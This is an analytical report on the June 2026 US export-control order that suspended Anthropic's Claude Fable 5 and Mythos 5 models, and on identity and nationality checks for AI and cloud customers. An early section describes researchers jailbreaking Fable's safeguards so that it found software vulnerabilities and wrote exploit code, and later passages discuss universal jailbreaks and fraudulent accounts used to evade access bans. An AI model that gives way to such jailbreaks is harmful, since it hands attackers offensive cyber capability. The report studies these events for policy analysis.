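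Anthropic's rule also depends on identifying a customer's owner. The Financial Times reported that Ant Financial, a payments company linked to Alibaba, had given employees Claude accounts through its Singapore entity, while ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had reimbursed engineers who paid for personal subscriptions and connected through private networks that hid their location. Other Chinese companies used foreign subsidiaries to reach Claude through cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. These practices broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly not American or Chinese law. Anthropic responded by looking for signs such as the time zone set on a user's computer.

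## Barring a whole class: the June 2026 order on foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The time zone on a user's computer can suggest where the user is, but not their citizenship. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign persons, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

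### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Both have the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, among other things. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to use for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. A US official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several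 calls with officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, and it took effect at once. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central sentence, which required a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, as the company noted the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

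A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable a greeting every minute, and Fable kept answering until 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Either the 90 minutes started much later or officials did not enforce the deadline.

### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

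Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the shutdown to the company having "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A supplier can exclude a class of users only if it can tell, when a request arrives, whether the sender belongs to that class. Anthropic could see email addresses, payment details and network addresses, some of which suggest a location. But location is an unreliable guide to nationality, since a French student in Boston would look American and an American on holiday in Lisbon would look Portuguese.

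Anthropic could therefore confidently classify only a few of its users as foreign or American. Serving any of the rest risked an unlicensed export, with penalties attached, whereas refusing an American risked only a lost sale and an angry customer. The safe choice was to treat everyone it could not classify, and so almost all its users, as foreign.

Under its own ban on users in China, by contrast, Anthropic can serve people whose location is uncertain and close their accounts if it later learns they are in China, because it faces no fine for breaking its own rule in the meantime.

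Checking passports would not have been enough to identify foreign persons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so an engineer with an Indian passport and a US green card was free to use Fable. Business accounts were harder to screen, because a company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person but some of the employees using its account may be. Anthropic would have had to learn each employee's status or rely on the customer's word. Identity verification might have let the company readmit some individuals over the following weeks, but it could not have been completed in one evening.

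The order could work as written only for Anthropic's own staff, because American employers must record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June the government eased the problem for some customers by exempting named organisations and their foreign employees.

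### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter referred to the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 supports the concern. The company says the model is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. Only the safeguards prevented Fable's users from using that ability, so a good enough jailbreak would have made it available to any subscriber.

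Anthropic had also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Even if officials did not think Amazon's technique was catastrophic in itself, they had reason to act because outsiders had found a gap within three days of the launch, when government systems were not ready. A successful attack on a power grid could not be undone, which was a reason to restrict access first and restore it later. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the national security agencies had strengthened their defences, perhaps within weeks.

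David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made the case more strongly. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (summarised in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The order had a reasonable basis for covering all foreigners and not only Chinese and Russian users. Anthropic told reporters that it already prohibits use from within China, but it had also accused Chinese companies of reaching Claude through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. An order limited to people who appeared to be in China would have relied on the filter those companies had already evaded. But a reseller who can pose as a Singaporean customer can also pose as an American one, so this reasoning supports switching the model off for everyone, which is what happened,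 better than it supports sorting users by nationality.

Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak had exposed. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, the order denied China's hackers a capability they could already get from a Chinese model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

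The tests address the claim about this jailbreak but not the worry about future ones. Anthropic responded that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. This is the weakest part of the government's case, because the risk it described was general but the order applied to one company, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

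Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. Lutnick's letter did not set out the evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's tests.

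Kessler also said that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Commerce could therefore require a licence for the great majority of the world's population without them. Adding one company to the Entity List, by contrast, takes a majority vote of a committee that includes those departments.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for two more weeks. The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to report serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly.

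On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, citing a new risk evaluation and Anthropic's commitments. Commerce kept the right to reimpose it if Anthropic breaks those commitments or circumstances change (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

None of the new measures depends on nationality, and the classifier blocks the same request wherever it comes from. Tighter limits on everyone's use of Fable and closer government oversight of Anthropic replaced the restriction on who could use the models.

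The threat of a similar order may outlast this one. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to voluntarily show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Is using a model remotely an export?

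Export law covers sending controlled items abroad. If Anthropic sent Mythos's weights to a customer in Paris, few lawyers would doubt that this was an export. When that customer types a question, however, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer goes abroad. Commerce had to treat sending the answer as an export too.

The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

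BIS's earlier advice weighs against the letter. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and companies across the industry had relied on them.

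For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California as exporting it to India. But the rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

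The best argument for treating access as a release is that customers can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review replies that the rule exempts object code, even though object code can reveal its secrets in a similar way. Commerce could answer that distillation is already happening, as Anthropic's own accusations suggest. Even so, distillation is a much better reason to control customers who send millions of prompts than to ban a tourist from asking one question.

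Rozenshtein suggests that the restriction could instead rest on the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. This theory fits the danger officials described, but the letter restricted the whole models, not particular answers. To justify a blanket ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

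The order's scope is also hard to reconcile with its second ground, the rule on military intelligence. That rule concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied to citizens of Canada and Japan too. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign national.

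Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress raised a procedural objection to the first ground. They asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice steps that they said section 4817 requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked about the technical evidence and whether other developers' models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

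Commerce would probably have had solid legal authority to control only the weights, though it would still have had to deal with the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, the one earlier attempt to control them. Its claim to control ordinary use of a chat model is much weaker. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, called its legal backing "novel and uncertain".

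### The customer who sued

A court could have settled the question in Legion LegalTech v. United States. Legion, an American company that makes software for litigation lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. The order would have cut them off even if Anthropic could have sorted its users perfectly, but the rest of the company lost Fable only because Anthropic could not.

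Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), because a small company could not recover from what it lost while Fable was off. It asked the judge to cancel the order. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion stressed in its complaint that Anthropic had acted only under threat of enforcement. This mattered because the letter had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, so the government could have blamed the company for Legion's loss.

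Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether Commerce had the power it claimed, so the department could send a similar letter to any AI company and face the same legal arguments again. A customer may also find it hard to get a ruling next time, since Commerce can lift an order before a court decides the case.

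### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill that would give Commerce much of the power it claimed in June. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports, issue licences for it and penalise violations (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026).

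Its supporters were thinking mainly of chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) argues that foreign adversaries should not be able to use the cloud to access American chips they are barred from buying. BIS has since dealt with part of that problem in its November rule.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This definition covers much more than chips. It also isn't limited to people abroad, since a foreign student in Boston who uses a server in Virginia would fit it. It names no countries. The secretary would have to keep congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not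 need their approval.

The definition includes negligently provided access, although the bill leaves the standard of proof for criminal cases unchanged. A provider that never checked who its users were might therefore face civil penalties, which would give it a strong reason to start.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power in June, since Congress would otherwise have had no need to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about existing powers. Even if the bill becomes law, Commerce would still have to show that a model is an item under its control. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee (U.S. Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The legislation was still pending at the end of June 2026.

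### Foreign staff at AI companies

The deemed-export rule makes foreign employees a separate problem from foreign customers. Some foreign employees work directly with weights, source code or unreleased models, where the government's legal case is strongest. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign staff from both models, and the 26 June exemption restored their access only to Mythos 5. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worried the government.

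Other companies besides Anthropic could be affected. Administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the strongest models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which recounts this, cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so a rule like June's would cover a smaller share, but companies do not publish the figure.

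Just Security proposes vetting these employees instead of excluding them. Defence contractors and chipmakers have long used technology control plans, which set out who may handle controlled technology and under what conditions. An AI company would need to adapt these plans because its staff can obtain sensitive information by prompting a model as well as by opening a file. Just Security therefore proposes logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

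The amount of vetting would depend on the harm an employee could do:

- most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of the restricted-party lists;
- people who use unreleased models or run tests involving cyberattacks or weapons would also face questions about their ties to certain countries;
- the few who could copy the weights or disable the safeguards would go through something closer to a government security clearance, with continuing checks.

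The middle level borrows the "substantive contacts" test from arms export rules, which covers contacts such as regular travel to a country of concern or continuing business ties there. This is fairer than a test of nationality alone, because an employee can show that the contacts are harmless. But a Chinese researcher is much more likely to visit China regularly than a Canadian one, so the test could still mostly affect the same nationalities. Discrimination law also limits how far a company can go.

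California law also complicates deeper checks. When an employer there hires an outside firm to investigate someone, it must disclose the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a company does not want to show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could do the sensitive part of the check and give the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum from early June already mentions help with vetting staff. If companies received only a recommendation, employees might never learn why they had lost access.

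Vetting would not remove the need for licences. Exceptions in the regulations let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for citizens of China, the largest foreign source of elite AI researchers. A company has to apply for a licence for each Chinese employee and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. Under the stricter arms rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Just Security proposes keeping these employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them do most other work.

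## Checking the identity of every customer

A supplier has to know who a customer is before it can confirm that they are not on a restricted-party list. If it accepts whatever name people type, a listed person can enter a false one. Enforcing a list therefore requires reliable identifying details from every customer, even though almost none of them are on it. Rules that exclude a whole class of people also require checking everyone. To exclude only foreigners in June 2026, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its American users too. Bans add to the need for identity checks, since a banned user can return as a new customer.

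### How airlines and banks came to check everyone

The No Fly List names people whom the US government does not allow on flights to, from or within the United States. Airlines used to compare passengers with the list themselves, often using little more than a name. In 2004 Senator Edward Kennedy told a hearing that airline staff had stopped him several times because his name resembled an alias on a government watch list.

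In 2009 and 2010 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over from airlines the job of checking passengers against watch lists, under a programme called Secure Flight. Airlines must now send it every passenger's full name, date of birth and gender before departure. The TSA replies with an instruction to issue a boarding pass, search the passenger more thoroughly or refuse boarding. The extra details help innocent travellers because the TSA can more easily distinguish them from listed people with the same name. The programme also gives the government the travel plans of everyone who flies. The TSA's policy is to delete records within seven days of the journey if its software clears the passenger.

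Secure Flight also depends on a second check at the airport, where an officer compares the passenger's face with an identity document. Someone who booked under a false name would need a matching false document. An online supplier has no checkpoint, so it has to make this comparison through the customer's camera.

Under the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act, banks must themselves collect and verify each customer's identity details, find out who really owns or controls a company that opens an account, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Egan and Heim (2023) report in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that regulators did not enforce the reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Once banks were reporting cash transactions above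 $10,000 a day, some customers split their deposits to stay under the limit. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, though identity checks account for only part of that.

### Two proposals for cloud providers

Egan and Heim wanted a similar duty for cloud providers, which rent out computing power, but only for their largest customers. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can easily calculate how much computation a customer has bought. The proposed starting threshold was the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached it in 2023. Providers would track each customer's total and begin the checks before it crossed the threshold.

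Above the threshold, a provider would ask for proof of incorporation, a list of directors and the purpose of the work. It would also collect the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of each key person and beneficial owner (someone who ultimately owns or controls the company). It would then report "high-risk" customers to the government. A customer could be high-risk because it was on the Entity List, because its funding was unclear, or because a director currently worked with a research institution in a country of concern. The checks would therefore have given officials new names to consider for the lists.

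Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese customers because a provider can end a rental at any time, and because they feared a ban would push China to build its own capacity sooner. But they conceded that a customer could, like the bank depositors, split a large training run into smaller projects below the threshold. Providers would also find it hard to verify customers' stated uses, because some sell "confidential" computing that prevents the provider from seeing the customer's data.

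In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set no minimum size for identity checks and covered even free trials. It also addressed a different problem, foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up.

Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and network addresses, but verify the identity only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Beneficial owners included anyone who owned at least a quarter of a company. Americans would have supplied the same basic details because providers could not otherwise work out who was foreign. BIS was unsure whether these details would be enough to tell Americans from foreigners, and asked the public for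 its view.

The proposal let providers use documents or other evidence, provided they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. BIS decided against collecting national identity numbers, which it thought too burdensome to verify. The proposal required providers to have a procedure for customers they could not verify, such as refusing the account or monitoring it, and a remedy for legitimate customers who failed verification. Providers also had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, so that investigators could access them. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks, and a provider would have had 30 days to drop one that did not.

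A provider could apply for an exemption for itself, a reseller or a type of account if it had a good programme for preventing abuse. The rule did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers. BIS estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, a wide range because BIS did not know how many telecommunications resellers also sold cloud services. Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, since experienced attackers know how to get around them.

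The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the rule's sections on foreign resellers and on reporting large training runs relied on a 2023 executive order that is no longer in force. The basic identity checks relied on an executive order from January 2021.

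### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS addressed rented computing power again in the November 2026 rule described earlier, this time starting with the companies that sell the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) sums up the exporter's duty as knowing its customers' customers.

To answer an exporter's questions, the operator of a foreign data centre has to find out several things about its tenants:

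- where each tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters;
- whether anyone in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo owns or controls the tenant, directly or through other companies;
- how much computing power such tenants can use there and in linked data centres;
- whether a tenant passes the computing power on, or uses it to train or supply models for a restricted company.

Suppose a data centre in Osaka has 400 tenants, three of them with Chinese parent companies. The operator must question all 400 to find the three. It can't safely ignore small tenants, because the limit applies to the total computing power a data centre provides to restricted companies, and several small tenants could reach it together. The limit is also fairly low, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer per year without a licence.

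Ownership questions go further here than under a 50 percent rule, because the wording covers direct or indirect "ownership or control" and, as National Law Review quotes it, sets no minimum share. BIS wrote in the rule's preamble that it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the restriction "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The licence requirement still depends on where a company is headquartered, so a small Chinese shareholding is a reason to ask more questions but does not bar the customer.

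Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they need. Operators have little time to renegotiate, because a data centre that was already supplying restricted companies above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt, but an operator relying on the exemption must file a notice with BIS, so it must know what the tenant is running.

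BIS had already tried a narrower version in a January 2026 rule on certain chip exports to China, which required recipients to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). BIS now says that a 2023 control already covered data centres abroad whose main user was a Chinese company. Some operators may therefore have needed to check who their customers were three years ago, when most lawyers believed that renting out capacity was allowed.

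That belief was well supported by BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing, which also weighed against the June order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the new rule appears to expand BIS's authority, and that BIS had earlier lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The outcome of a court challenge could depend on that history.

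The new control does not cover chips in a Virginia data centre, because they have not left the country, so a Chinese-owned company could rent them without triggering it. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to verify that customer's identity. American policy therefore now requires more knowledge about the customers of a data centre in Osaka than about those of one in Virginia.

### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

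Checking the users of a model is harder than checking the tenants of a data centre. Ansari points out that customers who train large models are few and sign long contracts. A model provider, by contrast, receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software. The developers still started checking identities without waiting for a law like the one that requires banks to do so.

OpenAI introduced organisation verification for developers in April 2025, saying it wanted to prevent unsafe use while keeping advanced AI available to developers generally. Someone has to upload a government identity document before the organisation can use the advanced models through the API. OpenAI accepts only physical documents, and each document can verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese report from June 2026. The report also describes a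 screenshot that a ChatGPT user posted on 17 June, which showed a request for a document and a live video in which the user had to turn their head and blink.

Anthropic began its checks in April 2026 through Persona, an identity-verification company. According to its page *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. The page does not name the capabilities. Anthropic can also require a check when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

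The user photographs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, screenshots, temporary paper documents, student cards or digital licences. It says the process usually takes less than five minutes and that most failures result from a poor photograph or an unsuitable document. Users can try several times and then ask staff for help.

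Persona holds the images on its own systems. As the data controller, Anthropic decides how the data are used and how long they are kept. Its staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and never to train models. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

Anthropic then changed its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026. The new text mentions a scan of the document, a selfie and a facial geometry template, which is a numerical description of a face that software can compare with others. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), spokesperson Michael Aciman said the change affected only a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and was meant to give them a way to appeal. The help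 page goes further than Aciman's description, allowing routine checks and checks tied to particular capabilities. The policy would let Anthropic check many more people than it says it does now, and Wallstreetcn reports that the company expects to require verification in more situations as AI agents take on more complex tasks.

### Age checks are a different matter

An age check only has to establish whether a user is over a certain age, usually 18, so the supplier does not need their name. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used a model to estimate whether ChatGPT users are minors. The model's inputs are the account's age, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. If the model classifies someone as probably under 18, ChatGPT restricts some content. An adult can lift the restriction with a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the region.

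Age checks do nothing against distillation or sanctions evasion, since a reseller with thousands of accounts can easily be an adult. Their errors also tend to be less serious than those of identity checks. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can still use a restricted version of the service, while a person who fails an identity check can lose their account. The two kinds of check are harder to separate at Anthropic, because it bans users under 18 and may discover someone's age while verifying their identity.

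A company that asks for a passport to prove a user's age also learns the user's full name, nationality and passport number, so the age check is also an identity check. The company could later use passports collected for child safety to enforce nationality rules, unless its policy or the law prevents it.

### What verification achieves

Verifying customers' identities gives investigators a name to start with and lets the company refuse a banned person's document if it is used again. Verified birth dates also make screening against government lists more accurate, though many flags would still be wrong because listed people are so rare.

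Verification also makes fake accounts more expensive. Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February 2026. If each had needed its own identity document, as OpenAI requires of organisations, the operators would have had to find about 24,000 documents, and as many matching faces if the check included a live selfie. If paying someone to pass the check cost $20, an invented price, the whole network would cost $480,000. That might ruin a small reseller, but a company that trains frontier models could easily afford it.

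A person can defeat the check by passing it honestly and then giving someone else the password, because the face and the document are both real. A thief can also get around it by stealing the login of a customer who has already passed. Live video is better at stopping someone who has only a stolen passport, unless they can also fake the video. Forged passport images like the Cambodian scammers' help explain why both companies require physical documents.

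Verifying a person's identity also reveals little about whom they work for. Kallang Vision, the invented Singapore company with an owner in Suzhou, could ask its Singaporean engineer to verify the organisation with OpenAI. Her passport would be genuine and would contain nothing about the company's owner. Enforcing Anthropic's ownership rule would still require somebody to look up the shareholders.

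It is hard to tell how much verification has achieved in practice. Anthropic's ban figures don't show how many people failed a check, gave up when asked for a passport, or came back with another person's document. The arguments about cost are plausible but unproven.

### The complaints about Russian passports

In October 2026 several Russians said that Anthropic had closed their accounts just after they verified their identity with a Russian passport. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, described two cases from social media. One man said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for work. Anthropic had charged him for another month two days before the ban, which he said it did not explain. Russians in Armenia and elsewhere replied with similar stories. The second man appeared to be in Russia, which Anthropic does not serve. He could still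 download his conversations, but his appeal failed.

The second man's location is enough to explain his ban. The first man was in New Zealand, a supported country, so his ban must have had some other cause. He might have opened the account while he was still in Russia, which would be enough for a ban under Anthropic's rules, or paid through an intermediary. Anthropic might also treat a Russian passport as a warning sign, or even as a reason for a ban. The Insider asked Anthropic for an explanation, but its report did not include one, so the cause is unconfirmed.

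Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026) counted this as the third wave of complaints that year. It reported that hundreds of Russians had lost access in the spring, but that some users had passed the check and kept their accounts. If those users used Russian passports, as the context suggests, a ban on Russian nationals is unlikely. Yuri Brisov, a lawyer quoted in the article, saw no campaign against Russians and thought they were indirect victims of a wider effort against fraud, because many rely on virtual private networks and grey-market payment services to reach Claude.

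These reports come from people who were angry enough to post, and nobody has counted the Russians who passed without trouble. But they do show that a check can leave people who honestly identify themselves worse off than people who don't. The head of a Russian company told Kommersant that an employee whose account Anthropic had blocked opened a new one and kept working. The company head still had his own account and guessed that this was because he had never given Anthropic any documents. If he is right, the man in New Zealand might have done better to abandon his account than to prove who he was.

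### The privacy objections

Passport scans and face templates are valuable to thieves, and a person cannot change their face after a leak. SC Media reports that critics have also objected to Persona's rules for keeping data and to investor Peter Thiel's stakes in both Persona and Anthropic. The shared investor is weak evidence of misuse, but it makes users less willing to rely on the two companies to police each other.

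The larger concern is that a verified name ties a chat history to a real person. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, divorces and politics, and an account under a nickname gives them some protection if the conversations become public or the police ask for them. Verification removes much of that protection. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists easier "user correlation and activity tracking" among the benefits for Anthropic, but a privacy campaigner could consider the same thing a harm.

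Some legitimate customers cannot pass an identity check. Anthropic, for example, does not accept digital licences or temporary paper documents, so someone with no other photo ID would fail. If a service with 100 million accounts checked everyone and 1% of legitimate users failed, a million people would need help or lose access. At five minutes per check, users would also spend more than eight million hours in total.

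Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum it needs, encrypts the data, limits Persona by contract and shares nothing for marketing. Keeping the images at Persona reduces what a thief could take by breaching only Anthropic. It offers less protection against a court order, since Anthropic's staff can open the records and the company says it will comply with valid legal demands. Users also have to trust Anthropic to keep its promises about future uses of the data, and a later policy could change those promises.

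A better reply is that anonymity can harm other people. Checking the operators' identities might have stopped some of the deception by the dating-app studio and the Cambodian scam network described earlier, or at least helped the police afterwards. The case for checking identity is strongest for dangerous capabilities and for customers who buy access in bulk, and much weaker for someone who wants a recipe.

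Forrester makes a similar distinction, noting that banks and hospitals check identity for high-risk transactions, while nobody needs a passport to use a search engine. It expects some users to switch to developers that don't check identity, or to run open models on their own computers. Those who leave may include many harmless people who dislike identity checks and a few dangerous people who don't want to be identified.

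### Checks that collect less

The simplest way to collect less personal data is to check fewer people. A supplier can let anyone ask ordinary questions and request an identity document only for a risky capability, an unusually large volume or a suspicious pattern of use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems already work partly like this. But the supplier has to choose the triggers, and people who use virtual private networks or foreign bank cards may set them off far more often than others. A careful reseller can keep each account's activity ordinary enough to avoid them. If the triggers are secret, honest users who set them off cannot tell what they did.

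Basing identity checks on what users want to do is fairer than basing them on who users seem to be. Everyone who asks for an advanced biology tool faces the same check, whatever their passport or payment card. Users can also keep their privacy by doing without the tool. But these checks do not help against distillation, which can consist entirely of ordinary questions.

A customer can also prove a single attribute without showing an identity document. A government issues a digital credential that holds a person's details as separate items, each of which a supplier can check against the government's digital signature. The person's phone then sends only the item the supplier needs, such as "over 18". The supplier can confirm that item without learning the customer's name or date of birth. Some mobile driving licences already work this way. Anthropic and OpenAI don't accept them, perhaps because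 a picture of a phone screen is easy to fake, but a system that read the signature directly would avoid that problem.

Proving one attribute, such as age, is not enough to enforce a ban, because a thousand accounts could present the same proof. A credential could also generate a code that stays the same whenever its holder uses a particular service and reveals nothing else about them. OpenAI could then limit each person to one account, or keep a banned person out, without learning their name. In 2024, BIS asked for comments on privacy-protecting ways to verify cloud customers.

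Government lists are harder to handle this way because they consist of names. Secure Flight suggests a partial solution. An independent body could check a customer's verified details against the lists and tell the supplier only whether it may serve that customer, as the TSA does for airlines. The supplier would hold less data, but the independent body would hold a great deal. If that body gave no reasons, customers refused by mistake would find it hard to prove the error.

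These designs also suit people much better than companies. A proof that Kallang's engineer is a Singaporean over 18 would satisfy an age rule and a nationality rule, but the supplier would learn nothing from it about the 70% owner in Suzhou. The supplier needs the company's ownership records for that, and those reveal more about the company but nothing about the engineer's private chats.

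## Lists of approved users

Most AI services accept any customer who is not on a restricted-party list and does not break the supplier's rules. A supplier that uses a list of approved users also requires customers to show why they should have access, even if their identity is not in doubt. In 2026 AI developers and the US government used such lists for the models best at finding and exploiting software flaws.

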